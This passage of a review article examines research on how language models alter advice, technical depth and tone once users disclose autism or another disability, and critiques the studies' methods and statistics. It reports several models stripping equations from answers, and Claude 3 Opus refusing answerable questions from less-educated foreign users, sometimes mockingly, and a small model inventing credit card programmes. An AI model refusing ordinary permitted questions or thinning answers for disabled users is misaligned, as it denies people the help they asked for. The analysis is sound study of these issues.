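Wohn and colleagues report that disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. The p-values in their appendix give 35, with Qwen3 235B on honesty just missing the threshold at 0.055. Those 35 include 22 of the 24 combinations for the four dilemmas above, but only 13 of the 48 for the other eight stereotypes.

The clearest null result is for the stereotype of low intelligence. In this scenario, the user has a hard problem at work that calls for calculus, and can hand it to a coworker or try to solve it. Every model passed validation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, advised giving up in 85% of answers to users who called themselves unintelligent, and in 37% when they called themselves intelligent. Disclosing autism changed its count of such answers by three, from 682 to 679, and no model showed a significant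 change. Opposite stereotypes of high and low intelligence might have cancelled each other out, but disclosing autism would still have made little difference to the advice a user got on this question.

The honesty dilemma, about whether to tell a friend that her boyfriend is unpleasant, also passed validation in every model. Disclosure changed the advice by at most about four points, and the direction varied by model. Gemini 2.0 Flash became slightly more likely to recommend telling the truth, and Qwen3 235B slightly less likely.

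The result for "mean" is much less informative, because the dilemma used to test it could hardly have detected a stereotype even if there was one. In that dilemma, the user must decide whether to point out a small mistake in a coworker's presentation. The models recommended speaking up in roughly 86% to 93% of answers with or without the disclosure, and for most models the trait made no difference either.

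Some of the significant shifts were towards recommending bolder behaviour, so disclosure did not always make these six models more cautious. GPT-4o mini told users to push for their own unusual idea in a group project in 70% of control answers and 82% of disclosure answers. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3 moved the same way by smaller amounts. GPT-4o mini also became nine percentage points more likely to tell users to demand that a coworker stop an annoying habit.

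The models also differed a lot from one another. The average relative gap across all 12 stereotypes was 0.25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.14 for Qwen3 235B and 0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 0.17 for all six models together. The invitation explains only part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's high average. When a classmate was worried about an exam, it recommended emotional support in 724 control answers but only 471 disclosure answers, and otherwise told the user to help with studying. This 21-point shift was larger than its shift on dating. After disclosure, it also recommended comforting a friend after a breakup or sharing a funny personal story less often.

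### How closely do the shifts follow the stereotypes?

Averages can move in the same direction for different reasons, so Wohn and colleagues also compared the 120 versions of each dilemma one by one. If a model advises autistic users to stay home because it treats them as introverted, disclosure should change the advice most in the versions where introversion does. The team measured this with a correlation, which is 1 when the two effects rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

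Some correlations were fairly strong, such as those for familiar choices in Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.60) and GPT-4o mini (0.48), and for invitations in Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.55). The highest correlation the paper highlights was 0.77, for GPT-4o mini on creativity, where the shift itself was modest. But the averages across all 12 stereotypes were low: 0.33 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.28 for GPT-4o mini, 0.22 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.10 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and almost zero for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 235B. The team concludes that stereotypes explain only part of the effect of disclosure.

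That conclusion is probably right, but the low correlations are weaker evidence for it than they look. Each version got only ten answers per condition. If a model recommends staying home half the time, about 90% of ten-answer samples will contain between three and seven such recommendations. That much noise pushes any correlation towards zero. The averages also include dilemmas such as the calculus problem, where disclosure had no effect that could follow a stereotype. The confrontation results are better evidence that something other than the stereotype is involved, because disclosure and the trait shifted the advice in opposite directions in two models.

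### Would another personal detail have changed the advice too?

The control prompt contains no personal information, so part of each shift could come from telling the model anything at all about the user. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended confronting the person in 782 answers when users gave no description of themselves, 570 when they called themselves calm, and 508 when they called themselves dangerous. When users disclosed autism, the count fell to 625, a smaller drop than when they called themselves calm.

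Models can also give narrower advice when they know more about a user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without user information. One test combined 50 invented users with 100 open-ended requests for advice and checked how many of the options useful to each user appeared in the answers. On average, the narrowing of options was 41.7% worse when the models had a profile or memories of earlier chats. These profiles were far from neutral, since they covered age, job, money, health and more, but a disclosure could have some of the same effect simply because it is personal.

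The presence of a self-description alone doesn't explain the largest shifts. In the invitation dilemma, every model's advice moved in one direction from the control when users called themselves extroverted and in the opposite direction when they called themselves introverted, so the models were also responding to what the description said. A control with a neutral self-description would be most useful for the confrontation results and the smaller shifts on dating.

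### What a forced choice can't show

Because the models had to pick A or B, the audit can't show how often they would have offered a compromise, or whether disclosing autism would have made one more likely. The required format also made the models choose before giving reasons, and a model that works through a problem first might choose differently.

The dilemmas also give the user a reason to hold back. The worker in the original is "drained by the long work day", and the person with a date is anxious and unsure about going. A model may put more weight on tiredness or anxiety after learning that the user is autistic. It might not discourage an autistic user who says they are looking forward to the evening, but the audit didn't test that. Doubt alone isn't enough to change the advice, since disclosure made no difference for the user with the calculus problem, who was unsure about being smart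 enough.

The audit introduced each disclosure with "I have the following attribute", which few people would type. It also did not test prompts in which the user states a need instead of a diagnosis, as many of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed did. "Loud bars wear me out" would give a model a much better reason to suggest staying home than "I am autistic" does.

The counts also do not show which advice was better. Some of the 11 autistic adults Wohn and colleagues interviewed found the cautious answers supportive, while others found them infantilising.

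### Newer models and other conditions

No direct replication on newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Wohn and colleagues planned a follow-up on how disclosure changes the style and tone of free-form answers, but it does not seem to be out yet either.

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (April 2026) is the closest test on newer models. In it, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave free-form answers to 24 questions. Some prompts included a profile of a user with ADHD, autism, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD. Several questions invited advice on masking, which means hiding neurodivergent traits to pass as neurotypical. In one, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal.

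Two language models then graded how far each answer encouraged masking, on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the profile barely changed the average, which went from 0.56 to 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.78 to 0.76 for GPT-5. The average fell clearly only when the prompt also told the models not to recommend masking. Naming the user's condition therefore had almost no effect by itself on this kind of advice. This doesn't show whether these models would still send the autistic worker home, because encouraging someone to act normal is different from encouraging them to stay away.

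The profiles did change the style of the answers, which became longer and gained headings. Words such as "maybe" and "might" fell from about two per answer to fewer than 0.5. But the profiles also listed the user's preferred format, level of detail and tone, so the models may have been following those preferences rather than reacting to the diagnosis. The published averages combine all four profiles, so they don't show the effect of autism separately from that of ADHD or dyslexia.

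The two graders also scored infantilising, stereotyping and pathologising, but their agreement statistic was around zero or below. Nearly all the scores were at the bottom of the scale, which can make this statistic very low even if the graders rarely disagree. The scores suggest that obvious examples were rare on these 24 questions, but they don't establish that the newer models avoid these faults.

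Audits of other disclosures have mostly measured different outcomes. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "I'm disabled" to posts from people in distress, and used "student" and "teacher" as neutral controls. The autism audit lacks this kind of comparison. They tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several of the models more often attributed the distress to identity-related hardship when the user's identity was marginalised. In *Please Reach Out* (2026), models referred users to professional help far more often when a message mentioned any mental health symptom.

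Neither study tests whether a disclosure changes which of two everyday options a model recommends, and there seems to be no such audit for ADHD or dyslexia. The autism results can't replace one, because the stereotypes differ. People with ADHD are commonly stereotyped as impulsive, so a model that relied on this stereotype might warn them against a sudden change of plan, or treat it as something they would enjoy. Researchers would need to write new dilemmas and validate them against the traits that people associate with ADHD.

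## Do explanations lose technical content once a disability is mentioned?

Technical explanations seem to lose content when a user mentions a disability. The clearest case is physics, where answers from five models lost most of their mathematical notation. Nearly all the evidence comes from the audit by Upadhyay and colleagues, which is stronger evidence that content is lost than of how much is lost.

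The team assembled 500 questions, 50 in each of ten fields, with the hardest at graduate level. Five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answered them: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS, Mistral-14B-Instruct, Gemma and Qwen. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS came out in 2025, and the paper doesn't give versions for Gemma or Qwen. Eighteen of the 26 disclosures, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility," concern sight, hearing, movement or speech and give no reason to think that the user needs simpler physics.

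The audit tests for content simplification, which removes or reduces the substance of an answer. Format adaptation, by contrast, changes only the presentation, for example to suit a screen reader.

### An options formula and a blood pressure drug

In one example, a user asks for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which financial firms use to price options (rights to buy or sell a stock at a fixed price). Without a disclosure, the model derives the equation by setting up a portfolio and applying a rule of calculus for randomly moving prices, then adds the solution. When the user has first asked how to make the screen reader JAWS read out code properly, the model gives no derivation or equations. It lists four things that affect the price, compares an option to an insurance policy, and offers to add the mathematics or stay "at this conceptual level".

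Upadhyay and colleagues write that screen readers handle well-structured mathematics "without issue", which overstates how well they work. According to *StereoMath* (2025), JAWS reads √(3i) − 2i and √(3i − 2i) the same way, and listeners have to remember partial results when a program reads a formula straight through. *MathReader* (2025) describes reading LaTeX, the markup in which chatbots usually write equations, as extremely hard for visually impaired people. But these are reasons to present equations differently rather than omit them. *Accessibility for the Working Mathematician* (2025) treats formulas, like images, as content the writer must make readable by a screen reader. A model could write the equation out in words or ask which format works.

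In the second example, the user asks for help with a macro for voice-dictation software, then asks how ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure. This time the answer stays just as technical. It leaves out how the body makes angiotensin I but adds that this molecule is a chain of ten amino acids. Two answers to the same question normally differ in small ways like this.

On the audit's overall index, where 0 means no measured change, the drug pair scores 0.04 and the options pair 0.68. Both are extreme cases, since the average is 0.13 in medicine and 0.23 in finance. The pairs differ in field and disclosure, so comparing them can't show whether the field or the disclosure caused the gap in scores.

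### How the two indices work

The first index, EARS, measures lost content:

EARS = 0.45 × notation loss + 0.30 × coverage loss + 0.15 × terminology loss + 0.10 × loss of reasoning words

Notation loss measures how much notation density falls, ignoring any increase. Notation density is a weighted count per 100 words, with 6 points for each block of LaTeX mathematics, 2.5 for each LaTeX command, 1.5 for each Greek letter and 0.8 for each unit. Similar scores measure the loss of terminology and of reasoning words such as "therefore".

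Coverage loss is the share of technically rigorous sentences in the control answer that have no close match in the disclosure answer, with mathematical sentences given double weight. For each rigorous sentence, software finds the most similar sentence in the disclosure answer and counts the control sentence as lost if the similarity is below 0.65.

The second index, IBI, adds a shift in tone:

tone shift = 0.35 × analogies + 0.30 × simplifying phrases + 0.20 × use of "you" + 0.20 × unrequested offers to change the level + 0.15 × phrases that underestimate the user

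IBI = 0.60 × EARS + 0.40 × tone shift

Each part of the tone shift is measured as an increase over the control, and the total can't exceed 1. The team gave content more weight because a complete answer still gives users what they asked for, even if it is patronising.

In the options pair, notation density fell from 8.4 to 0.2, so the notation loss is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 8.4, or 0.98. That adds 0.44 to EARS and 0.26 to IBI.

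The notation score is seriously flawed for auditing accessibility because a model that spelled out every equation in words for a blind user would get a high notation loss without removing any content. Even "E = mc²" scores no points when typed as ordinary text. The options answer did lose its mathematics, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether an answer lost content or usefully changed format.

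### What the audit found

| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EARS (content loss) | 0.340 | 0.301 to 0.387 |
| Notation loss | 0.235 | 0.170 to 0.307 |
| Coverage loss | 0.695 | 0.652 to 0.743 |
| Tone shift | 0.062 | 0.046 to 0.080 |
| IBI (content and tone) | 0.229 | 0.204 to 0.259 |
| Drop in reading grade | 0.855 | 0.534 to 1.208 |

The coverage figure of 0.695 is doubtful. In the paper's breakdown by field, coverage loss averages about 0.43 and exceeds 0.695 only in art. The two sets of figures can't both be right for the same pairs. The EARS averages do agree, at 0.340 and 0.338, so the problem seems to be in the component scores.

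The fields differ a lot. The last column below leaves out notation and rescales the other three parts of EARS.

| Field | EARS | Notation loss | EARS without notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Mathematics | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Art | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Computer science | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Finance | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sociology | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
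| Sports | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Geography | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Medicine | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Physics ranks first only because of notation. Without notation, it falls to seventh, almost level with medicine, which had the lowest EARS. The models may have kept the physics explanations and dropped the equations, or written some of the equations as ordinary text.

Averages also hide uneven losses. In mathematics, the median EARS was 0.28, well below the average of 0.48, and the middle half of the pairs spanned 0.83 of the scale, so many answers changed little while others lost most of what the index measures. Every model's average EARS was positive, ranging from 0.25 for GPT-OSS to 0.41 for Gemma.

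Upadhyay and colleagues also compared disclosures of autism, ADHD and dyslexia with sensory and motor disclosures. EARS was 0.013 higher for the first group (interval −0.004 to 0.030), so there was no clear difference in content. The tone shift was 0.029 higher (interval 0.016 to 0.042). Some prompts in the first group asked for literal or step-by-step help, which could account for part of the tone difference.

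If the models were simplifying because a disclosure suggested that the user might not understand, we would expect a larger content gap between these groups. The lack of one could mean that the models simplify as much when a user mentions a wheelchair as when a user mentions dyslexia. Much of the score could also be ordinary variation, which would affect both groups equally.

### Why reading scores miss the missing equations

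The average reading level of the answers fell by less than one school grade, from 12.7 to 11.8 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale. Physics had one of the smallest drops even though it lost a lot of notation, because the formula uses only sentence length and syllable counts. The options answer lost its entire derivation and still scored 11.8, a level close to the end of secondary school.

Readability scores can fail to distinguish explanations deliberately written for different education levels. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 wrote explanations for readers with elementary, high school and graduate education, and the scores of the three sets often overlapped.

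*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, that tracks how expert the user seems. Strengthening the pattern raised the reading level of answers. Mentioning the user's race or gender also changed the pattern but barely changed the reading level. The paper didn't test disability, so it isn't evidence about disabled users, but it suggests that a model's internal estimate of a user's expertise can change even when the reading level of its answers hardly does.

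### What human raters preferred

Upadhyay and colleagues asked 100 students and professionals to compare pairs of answers, in random order and without knowing which one followed a disclosure. Across 300 comparisons, raters judged that the answer given without a disclosure provided better access to the requested knowledge in 82.4% of cases. They preferred the disclosure answer in 3.6% and had no preference in the rest. In 65.3% of cases, they judged that the content had become simpler even though the user hadn't asked for that.

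The ratings also correlated with the indices. Answers with a higher IBI were rated less respectful (a correlation of 0.76), and those with greater coverage loss were rated as having less depth (0.71).

These results are hard to explain by chance, since raters would prefer each answer about equally often if the disclosure did nothing. But the paper doesn't say how the team chose the pairs. If the team picked pairs with large losses, the 82.4% figure applies to bad cases rather than typical ones. Raters who didn't know about the disclosure also couldn't judge whether an answer suited someone using a screen reader.

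### How much of the average loss is real?

The supplement doesn't compare control answers with each other, so how much they differ by chance is unknown. It does test the weights, using four alternative schemes and 1,000 random combinations. Physics, mathematics and art remain the most affected fields, so the ranking doesn't depend on the chosen weights.

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that weaknesses in the sentence-matching software largely cancel out because it processes both answers. They would cancel if the researchers had subtracted the loss measured between two controls, but they didn't. Two good derivations can use different steps, and the software would count many of their sentences as lost. This matters a great deal because coverage makes up nearly two fifths of the average EARS in the field breakdown.

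The physics average of 0.80 is still too large to be explained by chance. If the added text had no effect on notation, the second answer would have less notation than the control in at most half of the pairs. No pair can score above 1, so the expected average would be at most 0.5. Mathematics, at 0.47, and the other eight fields are below that limit, so this argument can't show whether their results are due to chance.

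The drop in reading grade is some of the best evidence that the answers really changed, even though reading grade doesn't capture most of the missing equations. The drop is a plain difference, so increases and decreases cancel out, and its interval excludes zero.

Neither result proves that the disability caused the change, because 16 of the disclosures come in an earlier turn and the control has no earlier turn. The ten prefixes avoid this problem, but the paper does not report a separate average for them in the main audit.

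The average of 0.34 is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the loss that disclosures caused. The true loss could be much lower, especially outside physics.

### Commercial models and tutoring prompts

Upadhyay and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.2. They used only 66 combinations of question and disclosure, all from cases where the open-weight models had lost a lot of content. The worst 30 of the 330 resulting pairs had an average IBI of 0.42. These products can therefore give thinner answers after a disclosure, but the test doesn't measure how often they do so on ordinary questions.

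Sixteen of the worst 30 answers were about art, and none was about physics. Four of the art answers lost all the notation in their controls (a notation loss of 1.0), but those controls may have had very few symbols.

Ten of the 30 involved deafness and only two involved blindness. The paper suggests that models treat blindness as a need for a different format and deafness as a difficulty with comprehension. However, one of its deafness prompts includes "English is my second language" and asks for help with grammar, which gives a model some reason to use plainer English but not to leave out the financial content.

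In an older study, the effect depended on the task. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B to teach a "physically disabled" or "neurodivergent" student, among others. When the models wrote explanations, those for disabled students had lower reading grade levels, but when the models chose from ready-made explanations, they gave disabled students harder texts than "able-bodied" or "neurotypical" students. Unlike a user who mentions a wheelchair before asking about physics, the researchers also told the models to estimate the student's abilities, which probably encouraged stereotyping.

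### Users who seem less educated or less fluent

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, avoided many of the measurement problems by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They put a short biography before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone. Each answer can be marked right or wrong without reference to the control, and random errors don't build up in one direction.

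In one test, the biographies listed the same hobbies but differed in education and country. Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of science questions correctly without a biography, 94.1% for a well-educated American and 91.7% for a less educated American, but only 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 stayed between 95.4% and 96.2% throughout.

Claude 3 Opus also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography. Of its refusals to less educated users, 44% were condescending or mocking. In one, it described a question's terminology as outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Refusing is a more serious failure than simplifying an explanation, because the user gets no answer to a question the model could answer for other people.

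The results for Llama 3 8B show why a neutral control matters. Its accuracy on the science questions fell from 88.7% in the neutral control to 67.4% even for the well-educated American. A researcher who had tested only the less educated Iranian, at 66.0%, might have attributed the whole drop to education or nationality. The disability audit had no neutral conversation, so its results could lead to the same mistake.

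Some of the biographies were also caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, with lines such as "my talkin' ain't always proper". More natural prompts on newer models produce smaller effects. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. A one-point improvement on a four-point scale for an aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or organisation, raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but requests with weaker vocabulary and organisation got answers with the same weaknesses.

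A less fluent request can also be harder to understand, so some of that loss may be unrelated to how a model treats the user. Adding "I use a wheelchair for mobility" to a physics question doesn't change the question's wording, so an answer with less technical content is harder to excuse.

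## Do tone and accuracy change when a question mentions a disability?

Models' answers score lower on tone and accuracy when a question mentions a disability, but much of the drop may come from how researchers wrote the questions and graded the answers. The main evidence is *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025), which tested 21 models on pairs of questions, one with a disability mentioned and one without. Mentioning the disability often changes what an *AccessEval* question asks for, whereas the audit of technical explanations kept the question the same word for word.

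### What AccessEval measured

GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them by hand. The 234 neutral questions cover education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. Each is paired with nine versions that mention a disability, one for each type, which makes 2,106 pairs. The 21 models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2024 or early 2025.

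Every answer got three scores. The first comes from VADER, a sentiment tool that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms and combines their values. The second measures regard, or attitude towards people. For the third, the language model Qwen2.5-72B rated how relevant, complete, accurate and clear each answer was. The paper often calls this score factual accuracy, though accuracy is only one part of it.

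Panda and colleagues then counted the pairs in which the disability answer scored at least 5% worse than the neutral one.

| Disability in the question | Worse sentiment (% of pairs) | Worse regard (% of pairs) | Worse judge score (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 67 | 61 | 42 |
| Mobility | 62 | 63 | 42 |
| Speech | 60 | 56 | 48 |
| Sensory and cognitive | 56 | 52 | 36 |
| Neurological | 55 | 51 | 43 |
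| Vision | 52 | 61 | 37 |
| Genetic and developmental | 51 | 54 | 41 |
| Learning | 49 | 59 | 37 |
| Mental health and behavioural | 44 | 47 | 37 |

The paper incorrectly describes the answers about hearing as over 67% more negative. The 67% is the share of pairs in which sentiment fell, regardless of how far it fell. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 counts as much as a fall from 0.80 to zero.

Chance alone could produce figures of up to about 50%, so the sentiment figures for learning disorders and mental health are not evidence of a more negative tone. The figure for hearing is above 60% in all 21 models, so chance can't explain it.

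The judge column needs a different check, because many pairs tie on the ten-point scale and every figure is below half. Panda and colleagues also compared the average judge scores, and the disability answers scored significantly lower in all 21 models. Their test treats the pairs as independent, although each neutral answer appears in nine of them. Correcting for this could, at worst, cut the test statistics to a third of their size, and 19 of the 21 results would still be significant. So the lower scores are real for nearly all the models, but they could have several causes.

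Larger models tended to lose less on the judge score, but size made no clear difference to sentiment or regard.

### Do the paired questions ask the same thing?

Paired questions, one neutral and one mentioning a disability, often call for different answers. One neutral question asks how AI can improve diagnostics, and its partner asks how AI can improve diagnostics for patients with mental health and behavioural disorders, which is a different branch of medicine. Another pair asks for the best tools for remote work, first in general and then for professionals with hearing impairments. A good answer to the second should discuss live captions, which an answer to the first can leave out.

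Most of AccessEval's example questions make the disability part of the request, whereas a counterfactual pair would keep the neutral question and add "I am deaf" before it. A question about remote work with hearing loss, for example, requires the model to know about both, so it may be harder than the neutral question. A lower score could therefore mean that models know less about disability than about general topics. That would be a serious fault, but a different one from giving disabled people worse answers to the same question.

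The benchmark also mixes questions from users who disclose their own disability with questions about someone else's. Some come from "a traveler with mobility impairments", while others come from parents or teachers asking about children. The published results combine the two types.

Other questions imply a need that may not exist. When asked for the best credit cards for people with mental health and behavioural disorders, Llama 3.1 8B listed six ordinary cards and invented a mental health programme for each. It also made up a card from a mental health charity. It would have been better to explain that the diagnosis makes little difference to which card is best, and then compare interest rates and fees.

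The judge rightly marked the answer down for the inventions. But it also criticised the answer for omitting cards with simpler applications and "more straightforward reward structures", on the grounds that these might suit people with cognitive or emotional difficulties. Nobody had asked for a simpler card. A judge that applies this standard could penalise an answer for treating the person as an ordinary customer.

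### Two sets of marking instructions

The judge also had different instructions for each half of a pair. It assessed neutral answers as an expert in inclusive design and general user experience. It assessed disability answers as an expert in accessibility and assistive technology, and checked whether they gave "practical, disability-specific accommodations" and cited accessibility laws and standards where relevant. The same budgeting advice could therefore get a lower mark as a disability answer than as a neutral one.

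Panda and colleagues checked the judge against people. Three annotators scored 1,200 answers, and the judge's scores correlated strongly with theirs (0.84). But the annotators followed the same two sets of instructions as the judge. Their agreement suggests that the judge applies the instructions much as people do, but it can't show that a 7 for one kind of answer equals a 7 for the other.

The judge used the same instructions for every disability, so comparing disabilities with each other avoids this problem. On technology questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 7.9 out of 10 when the question mentioned vision, 7.4 for hearing and 6.8 for speech. Ministral 8B's averages followed the same order. On healthcare questions, each model's averages differed by at most about 0.1 between disabilities. These two small models were apparently worse at answering questions about technology for people with speech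 impairments than for blind people, or else the questions about speech were harder.

Some errors can be identified without comparing the answer to one where no disability was mentioned. Llama 3.1 8B suggested screen readers and Braille for people with hearing impairments, and captions and sign language interpreters for people with visual impairments. It seems to have associated all of these with disability in general rather than with specific impairments. A deaf user would probably spot the mistake at once, but a teacher asking for a deaf pupil might not.

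### What made the answers about hearing sound negative?

Sentiment tools that rely on word lists can't distinguish a gloomy answer from an answer about a gloomy-sounding subject. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, put disability terms into otherwise identical sentences and ran them through several sentiment tools. In one template, VADER's average score was −0.31 when the sentence named a disability and 0.00 when it described someone without one. VADER scored the phrase "Attention Deficit Disorder" alone at −0.57. TextBlob scored the same phrase at zero, so the lower score depends on the tool.

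An answer about disability will usually repeat the name of the disability, and each repetition can lower its VADER score. VADER counts "loss" as a negative word, for example. Useful advice can also lower the score. AccessEval's list of technology for people with hearing impairments includes flashing lights for alarms, and VADER counts "alarm" as negative too. A hotel guide that tells a deaf traveller to ask for a flashing fire alarm would therefore score lower than one that recommends the breakfast. This might partly explain why hospitality had the largest sentiment gap of the six subjects, at 66% of pairs.

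Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) found that "depression" was one of the terms VADER scored lowest, yet AccessEval's mental health questions had the smallest sentiment gap. Perhaps those answers also contained many words such as "support" and "care", which VADER counts as positive. Researchers could test the vocabulary explanation by deleting the names of conditions and devices from both answers before scoring them. Until then, the hearing result shows that the wording changed, but is weak evidence of whether the models were pessimistic or rude.

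### Pity

The best-known example of pity comes from BlenderBot 2.0, a now-obsolete research chatbot from Meta. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) sent it short introductions in *I'm sorry to hear that*. When the introduction was "I'm an autistic dad", the chatbot answered "I'm sorry to hear that" and asked about hobbies that help him cope. It offered no condolences to a left-handed grandmother and claimed to be one too.

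Smith and colleagues found other cases like the autistic father's when they combined nearly 600 descriptions of people with 26 sentence templates. They used a classifier to sort the replies into 217 styles, such as "sympathetic" or "curious". In the larger version of BlenderBot, sympathy varied more between descriptions than any other group of styles. For the 20 disability descriptions that drew the most distinctive replies, 30% of the answers contained the words "I'm sorry to hear", compared with 4.5% for 20 descriptions of gender, religion or sexual orientation chosen the same way. The average for disability was probably lower than 30%, because those 20 descriptions were the worst cases.

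Sympathy is sometimes appropriate, for example in reply to the template that begins "It's hard being". Smith and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of separating appropriate sympathy from the rest. They retrained the chatbot to use more similar styles for everyone, which reduced "I'm sorry to hear" from 30% to 19% for the disability descriptions, but widowed people were among those who lost the most sympathy. The method could detect that a description had changed the style of the reply, but not whether the change was appropriate.

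Later studies suggest that open pity has become less typical, although condescension persists. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally wrote about disability more positively than earlier models did. Taheri and colleagues report that disabled people in focus groups run by Gadiraju and colleagues still found models' writing subtly offensive and reductive. They also cite a study in which disabled people called models' explanations of ableism (prejudice against disabled people) "cold, calculated, and condescending". The small test of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described earlier found little obvious infantilising. None of these studies repeats Smith's test of a simple introduction, so they don't show how often a current chatbot would respond to the autistic father with condolences.

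### Idealisation

Models can also make disability sound better than it is. Bombieri and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B to imagine being a disabled person and write a social media post. The imagined person was autistic, blind, deaf or depressed, had cerebral palsy, or had an unspecified disability. The post had to introduce the writer and then do one of six things, such as describing the day's emotions or asking for advice. Each model wrote 360 posts. For comparison, the team collected about 1,250 first-person posts by disabled people from six Reddit communities.

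VADER, a sentiment analysis tool, rated 96% to 99.7% of each model's posts as positive, but 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. A depression classifier found signs of moderate or severe depression in almost half of the Reddit posts. It found none in GPT-4o mini's posts, even though a sixth of them were supposed to come from someone with depression.

The models also favoured words such as "grateful", "journey", "community" and "inclusion", while the Reddit users wrote more about jobs, pain, doctors and money. The generated posts tended to tell the same story, in which the writer meets a challenge, grows and reaches acceptance. Gemini 1.5 Flash, writing as an autistic person, mentioned painful noise and tiring company, then concluded, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". An autistic Reddit user described being constantly close to a meltdown and drew no lesson from it.

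However, the comparison exaggerates the gap. People often go to a support forum because something is wrong, and about one in six of the Reddit posts came from a forum for depression. The models were asked to write self-introductions, which are a cheerful kind of writing. A fairer comparison would have used introductions written by disabled people.

Bombieri and colleagues also had the models write posts as "a person", with no disability mentioned, and those were almost all positive too. The cheerfulness is therefore mostly a general feature of these models' social media posts. The disability posts contained less joy and more sadness than the posts by "a person".

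The disability did change the subject matter and the kind of story told. The posts by "a person" had more words about careers, festivals, dinners and adventures, and usually just described a day. The disability posts had more about struggle, strength and advocacy, and stories of challenge and growth appeared mostly in them. Some of this difference comes from the instructions, since one disability prompt in six asked for experiences of the disability. But the other five did not, and everyday topics such as dinner would have suited those posts too.

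These results come from models writing as a disabled person, so they don't show how the models respond when a user discloses a disability. They apply more directly when a deaf user asks for help with a profile or a charity asks for a sample story. In both cases, the draft may present an ordinary life as inspiring.

### Why a sentiment score can't detect condescension

Sentiment and respect can vary independently. Here are four invented replies to the tired autistic worker.

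| | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful | "Go if you fancy it, and have a great time." | "Skip it. You're exhausted, and the drinks there are awful." |
| Condescending | "You're amazing just for getting to work every day!" | "I'm so sorry. Living with autism must be terrible." |

A chatbot that switched from pity to gushing praise would get a better sentiment score but be just as patronising. Averaging scores over many answers can also hide the problem, because pitying and gushing replies can cancel out and make the average look neutral.

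Panda and colleagues treat a lower VADER sentiment score as a sign of bias, while Bombieri and colleagues treat very high scores as a sign of idealisation. Either interpretation can be right for particular texts, but someone has to read them to find out.

Researchers have started to look for condescension directly. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) lists several subtle forms of ableism that can sound kind, including exaggerated praise for ordinary tasks and "inspiration porn", which presents disabled people as inspiring mainly because they are disabled. *ABLEIST* (2025) scores infantilisation and inspiration porn separately in generated conversations about hiring. These scores come much closer to measuring what disabled users object to, but they still depend on a person or a model recognising it.

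Help can be welcome or ableist depending on how it is offered. The 2026 list of subtle ableism includes helping without asking whether the person needs it. But when disabled people in India judged comments for *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), they appreciated "Let me know if you need help!", which leaves the decision to the disabled person. They found "Aww, I feel so bad for your children", which assumes that the person's family is suffering, deeply patronising.

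## Do models expect less of pupils and job applicants described as disabled?

Models seem to expect less of pupils and job applicants described as disabled, though most of the evidence is about the models' wording rather than their decisions. In one study, older models gave simpler and more cheerful feedback on an essay when the prompt said the pupil had a learning disability. In hiring studies, models raised doubts about disabled candidates, overpraised them, and tended to choose a candidate without a disability when candidates were otherwise equal.

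Low expectations can show up as doubt about someone's ability, withheld criticism or overpraise. Suppose a pupil hands in an essay with a weak argument. A teacher who doubts the pupil's ability might suggest writing something shorter. One who withholds criticism might correct the commas but not the argument, and one who overpraises might call the essay brilliant. A single comment can do all three, but a teacher can also doubt a pupil's ability and still criticise every line.

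### The same essay with a different label

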